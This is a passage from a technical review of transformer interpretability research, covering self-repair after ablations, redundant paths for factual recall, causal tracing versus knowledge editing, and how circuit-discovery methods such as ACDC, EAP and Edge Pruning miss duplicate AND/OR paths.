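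In Chinchilla, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers. Compensation was incomplete at every layer past the thirteenth, so deleting one of these layers still did some damage. McGrath and colleagues also report that compensation for deleting attention layer 23 followed the size of the direct effect from prompt to prompt with a figure of 92%, though the amount restored was smaller. Almost all of the response to deleting layer 23 came from MLPs that suppressed the token less, whereas later attention layers contributed more after deletions earlier in the network.

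These experiments cover whole layers in one model and one kind of prompt, so they cannot show which heads compensate or whether the same heads do so each time. Compensation can mislead automated circuit searches, which delete parts in order of total effect and so may discard a part that matters in the intact model. Because compensation was usually incomplete, McGrath and colleagues expect these searches to still pick up some signal.

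Later work found that layers oppose each other in undamaged models too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the directions in which pairs of layers write to the residual stream (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite). In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, while layers further apart were mostly unrelated or mildly aligned. Each layer therefore partly cancels what the previous one wrote. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

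They did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models, and they tentatively suggest that architectural features such as dropout may be the reason. So GPT-2 small may be a poor guide to how newer models balance their layers.

Transformers that make predictions from tables of data also recover from damage. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports that performance drops when a layer is skipped, repeated or swapped with another, then recovers over the following layers, except that it typically did not recover from changes to early layers in TabPFN(2.5).

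### Two sets of layers for the same fact

The Hydra effect concerns the final token, where the model assembles its answer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied the earlier stage, in which layers add facts to the subject's tokens. For each of 2,000 facts, they searched for a small set of layers that was enough to produce the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B, and then did the same in Qwen3 8B.

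Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". The researchers first find the earliest layer after which the tokens of the name need no more processing. To test a layer, they feed its output at those tokens to all higher layers and check whether the answer is still "German". In this example, layer 9 is the first to pass.

The search then tries to skip layers below that point. Merkel's representation passes only through the chosen layers, while the skipped layers receive activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers are unnecessary. The search skips as far as it can at each step. Jumping from the input to layer 5 produces "English", but jumping to layer 4 still produces "German", and so does continuing from there to layer 8.

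These sets contained on average about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial representation of the name as a step. A third of the sets in Llama and 79% of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer.

Hochman and colleagues then let the search end at any layer. It found a different set of layers for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer, at about nine steps in Llama and ten in Qwen, and ended much deeper in the network. In Llama, their average last layer was 14, compared with 5 for the first sets. For about a third of the facts, the model still gave the right answer when the researchers joined the beginning of one set to the end of the other.

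The search tries one jump at a time rather than every combination, so it probably misses other working sets. It also cannot show that a model ever uses the deeper set when nobody intervenes. The depth of the alternatives also depends on the method. When skipped layers received a copy of Merkel's own representation instead of activations from the Gates prompt, the average endpoint in Llama moved from layer 14 to layer 18, although the number of steps hardly changed.

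### Finding a fact and editing it

If a fact can reach the output by more than one set of layers, finding one of them may be a poor guide to where to change it. Yet one line of work on editing facts began by trying to find them. In 2022, Kevin Meng and co-workers introduced causal tracing, a denoising method that estimates which internal values carry a fact. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works as follows:

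1. Run the model normally. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the normal values at one token and a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns.

Early and middle MLP layers had the largest effects on average, so the same researchers designed an editing method, ROME, that changes the weights of one such layer. In GPT-J, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

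Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this reasoning holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knows, used ROME to replace each with a false one, and repeated the edit at nine layers. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved. If tracing finds where a fact can best be changed, edits should work better at layers where that fact has a large tracing effect.

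Edits did not succeed more often at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6 the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts traced mainly to layers outside the range that editors usually change, such as layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits to those facts still succeeded.

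These figures are partly due to ROME's average score, which was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other measures of success, other editing methods, and tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained less of the outcome, and the tracing effect improved the prediction by at most 3.2 percentage points. The tracing effect was most clearly related to editing success when the edit used the same noisy input as the tracing, an artificial task with little practical use.

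The result shows that a fact's tracing effects do not indicate which layer to edit, but tracing may still be right about where the model carries the fact. Hase and colleagues point out that tracing correctly identified the subject's last token as an important position, and that ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. In their view, tracing locates the information during a normal run, while editing depends on where a change can override that information. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to.

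Additive recall is one possible explanation for this, since an edit only has to add enough support for a new answer to outweigh the old contributions, wherever those come from. Hochman and colleagues propose instead that if the subject has to pass through several steps, an edit can succeed at any of them, whether or not the fact is stored there. They did not test this by editing.

All of this evidence comes from short English prompts and models no larger than GPT-J, and Hase and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently. Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that generate text by filling in masked words. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, edits worked well over a much wider range of layers, and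 the correlation was 0.33. These figures compare averages for each layer, so they do not show that tracing one fact reveals the best place to edit it.

Tracing results can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on which of three prompts was used. The examples are few, but someone who traced only one prompt before editing the fact could have chosen any of the three layers.

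Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) uses it to select a block of neighbouring layers for each model, with the strongest effects at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 11 in OLMo2-7B. The benefit can be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers of Gemma3. Tracing raised the success rate from 94.8% to 95.2%, and the score on a stricter test of whether edits carry over to related questions from 70.9% to 75.0%. It lowered the score on a strict test of whether unrelated facts stay unchanged from 19.8% to 17.4%.

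Other ways of locating a fact have given better results. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) picks out individual neurons instead of whole layers. Its edits succeeded more often than edits based on tracing and disturbed similar facts less, but they left the model somewhat less fluent. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, changed only the components that look up a fact, then tested whether the changes lasted. Their edits held up better than edits located by other methods when the question or answer took a different format, and the unwanted fact was harder to restore by retraining. Hase and colleagues had measured only whether an edit took effect at once, and a model can pass that test even if the old fact is easy to recover.

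## Why the remaining components respond: normalisation, anti-erasure and counterweights

In GPT-2 small and Chinchilla, later components partly compensate for a deletion, either by taking over the deleted component's role or by reducing their opposing contributions. Researchers disagree about how much each response matters. Some recovery happens even when no later component changes, because the model rescales the whole residual stream before computing its logits.

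### Copy suppression

The best understood of these responses comes from head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the head on ordinary web text and found that it mostly does one job, which they call copy suppression. Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should end in "war":

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, here "love".
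2. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love", because its queries match whatever word the model currently predicts.
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

To check this description, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head writes except its suppression of words that the model was already predicting. The reduced head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output. The original head's weights also fit the description. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten tokens that the head suppresses most.

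Copy suppression explains why the negative heads subtract less in the IOI task once the name movers are deleted. McDougall and colleagues added up the resulting changes in later heads' contributions, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total.

The backup heads respond differently. They attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the name movers are removed. When McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises Mary's logit, most backup heads changed little, so something else in the output must reduce their attention to the name. Copy suppression therefore explains a large share of the repair in this circuit, but not the behaviour of the backups.

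The two negative heads also compensate for each other. Once 10.7 has lowered a word's logit, 11.10 has less to suppress, so deleting 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Rushing and Nanda looked for repair outside narrow tasks. They ran Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on The Pile, the large text collection behind the Pythia models, and resample-ablated one attention head at a time. Most models processed a million tokens. For each token, they compared the change in the correct next token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect (DE):

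self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Since each head matters on few tokens, self-repair was averaged over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

Many heads in later layers showed partial repair, including some in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Attention and MLP blocks in the same Pythia layer run side by side, so nothing comes after a last-layer head that could compensate for it. Only the final normalisation step is left. This step (LayerNorm in Pythia, a close relative called RMSNorm in Llama) divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's size. A head with a large direct effect usually writes in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller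 number S′, and everything left in the stream grows by the factor S/S′. For a last-layer head,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.24 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5. The change in scale offsets almost half of the drop without any component responding.

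The size of this effect depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct logit even though that head had been supporting it.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Some of the raw ratios were extreme, so they capped each token's share between 0 and 100%. They note that the same average could arise if rescaling outweighed the head's direct effect on about 30% of tokens and did little on the rest.

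Rescaling also changes a logit difference less than it changes a single logit. A factor of 1.02 adds 0.24 to a logit of 12 but only about 0.07 to the IOI logit difference of 3.56. Studies that measure the logit difference between two answers should therefore find less repair from normalisation than Rushing and Nanda did.

### Neurons that had been opposing the head

When MLP layers follow the deleted head, some of the repair comes from neurons that had been opposing the head's output. McGrath and colleagues had already found that Chinchilla's late MLP layers subtract less after a deletion. Rushing and Nanda call the original opposition "erasure" and its reduction after deletion "anti-erasure", which they traced to individual neurons.

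A few neurons can provide much of the repair. Each MLP layer in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40% of cases the most helpful neuron in the final layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in a layer also change slightly, in both directions, and that these changes largely cancel out.

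They conclude that repair is partial and noisy, and that it probably has no single mechanism. On some tokens the model recovered more than the head had contributed. For some heads, a large direct effect on a token was a poor predictor of how much the logit would fall on that token.

In GPT-2 medium, Rushing and Nanda added the output of head 21.1 back into that head's input. The more of the output they added, the further the head's direct effect fell. They suggest that many layers correct whatever is still wrong with the partial answer in the residual stream. Repair would then be a side effect, since deleting one correction leaves the error in place for later layers to fix. They also mention evidence against this idea, for instance that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to be repaired.

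### The dose axis

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of the apparent disorder comes from the way researchers run these experiments. Deleting a component tests only one level of its signal, so researchers cannot tell whether another unit switches on when the signal disappears or responds in proportion to the signal at every level. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal gradually.

Most of their measurements come from the true-or-false task in which one or two MLP neurons carry just over half of a model's verdict. They call these neurons the core. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the attribute it asserts. Let a be a core neuron's value on the current statement, a′ its value on the partner and m the midpoint between them. Any value v that an experimenter puts in its place then has a dose:

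λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

The intact model has a dose of 1, and swapping in the partner's value gives a dose of −1. At a dose of 0, the neuron carries no information about which of the two statements is the input.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measure the contribution E of a later unit, such as an MLP neuron. They replace the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, and E is the resulting fall in the margin for the right verdict. A positive E means that the unit supports the right verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. This is a total effect, not a direct one. They find that

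E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here γ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core, and "own" is the unit's contribution when the core is neutral. A unit with negative γ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A unit with positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on, so its contribution falls as the signal weakens.

The fitted values for three neurons in Mistral 7B show how this works:

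| | Layer 31, neuron 8773 | Layer 24, neuron 4907 | Layer 24, neuron 5072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | counterweight | counterweight | relay |
| own | −0.393 | +0.095 | +0.070 |
| γ | −0.398 | −0.093 | +0.042 |
| E at λ = 1 (intact) | −0.791 | +0.002 | +0.112 |
| E at λ = 0 (neutral) | −0.393 | +0.095 | +0.070 |
| E at λ = −1 (swapped) | +0.005 | +0.188 | +0.028 |

In the intact model, neuron 8773 lowers the right verdict's margin by about 0.79. Neutralising the core reduces this effect to 0.39. The neuron's contribution rises by 0.40 because it has less of the core's signal to oppose, not because it has started to support the right verdict.

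Neuron 4907 looks more like a backup component. According to its fitted line, it has almost no effect in the intact model because its own support for the right verdict (+0.095) and its response to the core (−0.093) nearly cancel. The line predicts that the neuron supports the right verdict once the core's signal is gone.

The idealised backup in the proof from *Conditional Co-Ablation* follows the same arithmetic. The damage from ablating it is (1 − q)w, which grows linearly as the primary heads' signal q falls from 1 to 0. For units like these, "backup" and "counterweight" can describe the same behaviour. The accounts differ only if the response has a threshold, so that the unit does not respond until the signal drops below some level.

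### Testing the straight line

Ahmad and colleagues chose their units from the weights alone, searching for ones that strongly promote or suppress words related to truth, such as "true", "fake" and "illusion", in several languages. Of the 97 units they kept, 81 come after the core and can respond to it. They fitted each line to measurements at doses of 1, 0 and −1, using 478 to 598 pairs of statements per model, then took new measurements at ½ and −½.

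Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Across the four models, the lines predicted the new measurements with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

These results support a smooth, graded response more strongly than an exactly straight one. The 68 units passed a test for a non-zero slope, which many curved responses would also pass. The new doses also lay between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve should predict fairly well. A quadratic through the same three points predicted the new measurements with about a sixth of the line's squared error. But the curvature was small, and allowing for it changed the slopes by less than their standard errors. Beyond a full swap the responses level off, so Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses between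 −1 and 1.

Two other results suggest that the coupling exists before anyone intervenes. Units whose input weights align with the direction the core writes in tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This alignment predicts the units' effects in the intact model about equally well, so it is not specific to the slope. The same units also responded in the base models, before instruction training.

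Ahmad and colleagues then tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already chosen the components. They swapped the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 between prompts with the two names reversed, and measured how the ten heads in later layers responded. Seven of the ten fit the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13. Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response.

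The last of the ten, negative name mover 11.10, responded nonlinearly. When the researchers also held 10.7 at its swapped value, the response became nearly linear. This fits the finding by McDougall and colleagues that 11.10 adjusts to what 10.7 has already suppressed.

The IOI result is somewhat fragile. When Ahmad and colleagues refitted the lines without the measurement at λ = 1, two of the later heads no longer passed. A head in layer 8 passed even though it comes before the name movers and so cannot respond to them.

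### One mechanism or several

Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation was unlikely, but Ahmad and colleagues present standing opposition as one. The two studies measured different things, however. Rushing and Nanda deleted attention heads on general text and tracked direct effects, while Ahmad and colleagues mostly altered one or two neurons in a single true-or-false task and tracked total effects. Ahmad and colleagues also selected their units by vocabulary, so their split of 52 to 16 is weak evidence of how common counterweights are in a whole model.

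The dose axis is also harder to define on general text, because it requires a partner prompt with the opposite answer and most sentences have no obvious partner. When there are more than two possible answers, the same replacement value can be a different dose for each later unit.

The account suggests a source for some of the noise. When researchers resample-ablate the core in a true-or-false task, a donor statement of the same kind leaves the dose near 1 and changes little, while a donor of the opposite kind moves it to about −1. A later unit's contribution can therefore vary widely between donors even though its slope is fixed. Neither study tested whether this explains the noise on The Pile.

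Ahmad and colleagues calculated that rescaling by normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the change in their most prominent units, compared with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%. Much of the gap probably comes from the interventions. Deletion tends to shrink the residual stream, whereas a swap gives the neuron another value of the kind it normally takes. Ahmad and colleagues say their calculation does not apply to deletion.

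Rescaling also multiplies a contribution by a positive number, so it cannot change the contribution's sign. But one neuron in Gemma went from lowering the margin by 1.42 on true statements to raising it by 1.22 when the researchers pushed the core far past the partner's value.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, zeroed the heads that copy the right name in IOI prompts and split the recovery exactly into three amounts: the suppression that copy-suppression heads stopped applying, the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and the effect of the final normalisation. When they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 of the lost logit difference. The copy-suppression heads supplied 0.32 of this and the other heads and MLP layers 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

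The copy-suppression heads can restore at most the 0.41 they were subtracting in the intact model. When Gupta and colleagues removed twenty or more heads, the other components supplied at least twice as much of the recovery as these heads did, so copy suppression is only part of the explanation in this model too. The dose account could still be right, because the 0.51 may include other counterweights. Gupta and colleagues removed each head completely instead of varying its signal, so their experiment cannot show whether the response is proportional to the signal or all-or-nothing.

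The amount of repair also depends on the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after removing heads that together contributed 0.5 to the logit difference. The 410-million-parameter model recovered all of this and slightly more, but the 12-billion-parameter model lost 0.38. The copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 in the intact smaller model and only 0.2 in the larger one, so reducing their suppression can restore much less in the larger model.

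The remaining components can respond even when no component is deleted. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in the smaller model at low precision, the direct contribution of these heads fell by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

A whole layer's response to another layer also depends on how much that other layer contributes. Patrawala and colleagues found that when they reduced one layer's contribution enough, the next layer reinforced it instead of opposing it. They caution that a separate self-repair mechanism may be responsible.

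Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not exclude true switching. A unit that had no coupling to the core in the intact model and became active only after a deletion would be a counterexample to their account.

### Reading a zero ablation

If a component's signal can be stronger or weaker, setting it to zero does not necessarily remove the signal. Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to zero gives these doses:

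- On the true statement, λ = 2(2 − 0) / (1 − 3) = −2.
- On the false statement, λ = 2(2 − 0) / (3 − 1) = +2.

When the model reads the true statement, the ablation pushes the neuron past its "false" value. On the false statement, it doubles the normal signal for "false". If the two values were 3 and 2.8, the doses would be −29 and +29. Zero is a neutral replacement only when the midpoint of the two values is zero. All the doses in this example lie outside the range where the law holds, so a researcher cannot use the fitted lines to correct the result.

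Averaging over both statements hides these extremes because the two doses cancel. The remaining effect is that the neuron has the same value on both statements, so it no longer helps later units tell them apart. A counterweight then loses the difference it was opposing. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that replacing a component with any constant can release a counterweight but cannot reverse its response to the core.

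Mean ablation comes closer to neutral on average, though not for every prompt. For the IOI name movers, the median dose under mean ablation was almost exactly 0, but 40% of prompt pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9 had doses outside the range from −1 to 1. Differences in dose may partly explain why, in Erramilli's experiments, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference under mean ablation but slightly raised it under zero ablation. This explanation is still a guess, because Ahmad and colleagues report doses in this circuit only for mean ablation.

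Another reason Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation is that it changes the size of the residual stream the most. They suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed during an ablation, or choosing replacement values closer to what the model normally produces.

Ablating the suspected compensator in the intact model also helps. If the score improves, as it did when Erramilli removed the two negative name movers, the component was already opposing the answer. If the score barely changes, the component may be idle, or its support and opposition may cancel. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to vary the original signal in steps and see whether the component responds gradually or only after the signal falls below some level.

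## Duplicate paths that circuit searches leave out

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small by hand. Many circuits now come from automated searches, which mostly score an edge by how much the output changes when that edge alone loses its normal value. If two paths do the same job, the search can discard one or both.

### Three ways to search

ACDC, the program by Conmy and colleagues, tests one edge at a time. It replaces the edge's value with the value from a corrupted prompt, then uses KL divergence to measure how far the resulting predicted probabilities are from the full model's. If the divergence grows by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge, so later tests run in a network that already lacks some edges.

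ACDC has to run the model again for every edge, which is slow for large models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects at once with a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge with clean value e and corrupted value e′, the estimated change in the score L is

(e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e.

The gradient ∂L/∂e measures how quickly the score changes as the edge's value moves away from e. Two forward passes and one backward pass estimate every edge's effect, and EAP keeps the k edges with the largest absolute estimates. The estimates are rough: on a task about completing Python documentation, they matched the measured effects with an R² of 0.27. EAP still recovered circuits found by hand better than ACDC overall.

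Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, turn the search into a training problem. Each edge gets a mask z between 0 and 1, and the component at its end receives

z · (clean value) + (1 − z) · (corrupted value).

Training adjusts only the masks, not the model's weights. The goal is to keep the predictions close to the full model's while pushing as many masks as possible to 0, and the masks are then rounded to 0 or 1. On IOI prompts from 30 templates, Edge Pruning needed 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method for the same faithfulness. Bhaskar and colleagues also ran it on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges.

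### A circuit with six edges

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use a small example to show what these searches miss. Four components, A1 to A4, feed two others, B1 and B2. These feed C, the only component that connects to the output:

- B1 = A1 AND A2
- B2 = A3 OR A4
- C = B1 + B2

They call the three kinds of junction AND, OR and ADDER gates. Suppose that A1 to A4 each have the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so that C is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Changing one edge at a time gives these values of C:

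| Edge | Gate | C after noising this edge (normally 2) | C after denoising this edge (normally 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 → B1 | AND | 1 | 0 |
| A2 → B1 | AND | 1 | 0 |
| A3 → B2 | OR | 2 | 1 |
| A4 → B2 | OR | 2 | 1 |
| B1 → C | ADDER | 1 | 1 |
| B2 → C | ADDER | 1 | 1 |

This is the pattern that Heimersheim and Nanda described: noising misses both OR edges, and denoising misses both AND edges.

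EAP has the same problem. A network can compute the OR gate as 1 − max(0, 1 − A3 − A4). The gradient of this expression is zero when both inputs are 1, so EAP drops both edges. B2 then receives only corrupted values, and the circuit gives C = 1 instead of 2.

ACDC does better because its deletions are permanent. If it tests A3 first, the search goes as follows:

1. It noises A3 → B2. A4 keeps B2 on and C stays at 2, so ACDC deletes the edge.
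2. It noises A4 → B2. B2 now has no clean input and C falls to 1, so ACDC keeps the edge.

If the search tests A4 first, it keeps A3 → B2 instead. Either way, it keeps both AND edges, since noising either one lowers C to 1. The two possible circuits each have five edges and give C = 2, so they have the same faithfulness score.

A greedy denoising search has the opposite problem. It starts from the corrupted prompt, and a restored edge that makes no difference keeps its clean value for the rest of the search. If the search restores A1 first, C stays at 0, so the search discards A1 → B1. Restoring A2 then switches B1 on, so it keeps only A2 → B1. In the other order, it keeps only A1 → B1. It finds both OR edges in either order, but the finished circuit cannot switch B1 on, so it gives C = 1.

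Edge Pruning also keeps only one OR edge under noising, because a second would increase the size penalty without bringing the circuit's predictions closer to the model's. The masks' starting values determine which edge remains.

Conmy and colleagues had already reported the problem for ACDC in 2023, using a one-layer transformer with two heads feeding an OR gate. ACDC kept one head's edge, and an older method that ranks heads by gradients kept neither. They wrote that there were many easy fixes but explaining real models should come first. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on a similar transformer with each type of gate, and the results matched the analysis above.

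### The smallest faithful set and the smallest complete set

From these gates, Chen and colleagues derive two results:

- The smallest set of edges with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge from each OR gate.
- The smallest set with the best possible completeness contains every OR edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge from each AND gate.

In the example, each set has five edges, but a circuit that satisfies both conditions needs all six. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will therefore leave out duplicates even when it works perfectly. The smallest faithful circuit is also not unique. A model with ten separate two-input OR gates would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them, so the same method could return different circuits on different runs.

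Chen and colleagues test a circuit's completeness by deleting the whole circuit from the model and measuring how far the predictions move. A larger change means a more complete circuit. This is simpler than the test in the IOI study, which removes many subsets from both the circuit and the model. Chen and colleagues prefer the deletion test because sampling subsets gives unstable scores. For ACDC circuits, the subset test gave a score of 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.6 when they sampled five subsets, while the deletion test gave 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.13.

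The second result applies to one gate at a time. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues assume that each gate feeds straight into the output. Without that assumption, a much smaller set of edges can pass the deletion test. In the six-edge circuit, deleting only B1 → C and B2 → C sets C to 0. A circuit can score well while missing a duplicate path, as long as it contains an edge that both paths share.

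### Noising and denoising together

To recover all three gates, Chen and colleagues run both interventions and combine the results. Their version of ACDC adds the two effects and compares the sum with the threshold, and their version of EAP adds the two gradient estimates. For Edge Pruning, they learn two sets of masks separately and average them, because the gradients interfered when one set was trained for both aims. In the six-edge circuit, each AND or OR edge has a combined effect of 1 and each ADDER edge has 2, so ACDC keeps all six edges at any threshold below 1. Using both interventions at most doubles the computation, whereas testing every combination of components is infeasible.

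Comparing the separate noising and denoising circuits also sorts the edges into three types. Edges that only noising finds are AND edges, edges that only denoising finds are OR edges, and edges that both find are ADDER edges. This sorts the edges by interaction, because in the table above the denoising effect minus the noising effect is −1 for AND edges, +1 for OR edges and 0 for ADDER edges.

The sorting mislabels some edges. If one circuit is much larger than the other, ADDER edges missing from the smaller one look like AND or OR edges, so Chen and colleagues give both circuits the same number of edges. Greedy search also causes wrong labels. In the example, a noising search that tests A3 → B2 first removes it and keeps A4 → B2, while denoising keeps both OR edges. The rule then labels A3 → B2 as OR and A4 → B2 as ADDER, although the two edges are interchangeable.

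### Tests on GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested the method on IOI, on the greater-than task about years, and on agreement in sentences such as "Many girls insulted", which should continue with "themselves". First they checked whether the sorted edges behave like gates. On IOI, they took pairs of edges of the same type that enter the same component, removed one or both, and measured how much that component still affected the output. The last column applies the interaction formula to their figures:

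| Gate | Both edges kept | One edge removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.04 or 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.44 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 or 0.27 | 0.00 | +0.26 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.36 or 0.32 | 0.00 | +0.03 |

Part of this pattern follows from how the edges were selected. OR edges are by definition edges that a noising search discards, so removing one should do little. The new information comes from removing edges in pairs. Removing a second OR edge eliminates the effect, while removing a second AND edge adds almost nothing to the damage from the first.

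They then compared completeness for circuits of equal size. The table gives GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI after they deleted a 1,000-edge circuit, so a lower figure means a more complete circuit:

| Search | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| EAP | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| Edge Pruning | 32% | 27% | 26% |

EAP gains the most, as expected, because it finds no OR edges by noising. Denoising alone accounts for most of the improvement in every row, but noising is still useful because circuits from denoising alone were much less faithful to the model's behaviour. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits for ACDC and Edge Pruning, and clearly more faithful for EAP.

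Combining the interventions still misses some of what supports the behaviour. After 1,000 edges chosen by both interventions were deleted, the model still answered between a quarter and a third of the prompts correctly. Deleting 5,000 edges, about 15% of the graph, left accuracies between 9% and 21%.

The combined searches also gave more consistent results. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and counted the edges that appeared in one circuit of a pair but not in the other. They report only how much higher this count was for noising than for the combined search. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, it was higher by an average of 22 edges with ACDC, 5 with EAP and 90 with Edge Pruning. These improvements are small, since two such circuits can differ by up to 2,000 edges. Without the raw counts, readers cannot tell what share of the variation between runs comes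 from OR gates.

Chen and colleagues matched the edges ACDC found on IOI to the head classes in the circuit found by hand. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. ADDER gates tended to combine early and late layers, and the final output added up the three name movers. These patterns come from reading the circuit diagrams for one task and one search method, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether two heads in an OR gate do the same thing.

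The number of OR gates depends heavily on the search. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of the three edge types, whereas 605 of the 1,000 IOI edges from Edge Pruning were ADDER edges. Edge Pruning evaluates edges individually, so an edge that shares its gate's effect with other edges looks less valuable. These counts therefore do not show how much of GPT-2 small is redundant.

In a small experiment on removing unwanted behaviour, Chen and colleagues used three methods to find the circuit behind a set of harmful responses, and deleted the circuit each method found. The model's accuracy at giving those responses was 29% after deleting EAP's circuit, 31% after deleting Edge Pruning's and 13% after deleting the combined method's. They did not report how the deletions affected the model's other abilities.

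Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of gate may exist, such as XOR, which is on when exactly one input is on. When both inputs are on, the gate is off, and noising either input switches it on. When both inputs are off, restoring either one also switches it on. Both searches would therefore keep both edges, and the rule would label them ADDER edges, even though noising them together leaves the gate unchanged. In the earlier version, they also acknowledge that the combined circuits were not significantly more faithful than existing ones, which made their superiority hard to demonstrate directly.

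Researchers do not always find a second path when they look for one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the circuits that represent whether something is alive. The researchers deleted the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, searched the remaining edges again, and found no strong, compact replacement. They note that a backup could still exist if finding it required different prompts, a different score or a much larger set of edges. The search would also miss a second path that shared an essential edge with the deleted circuit.

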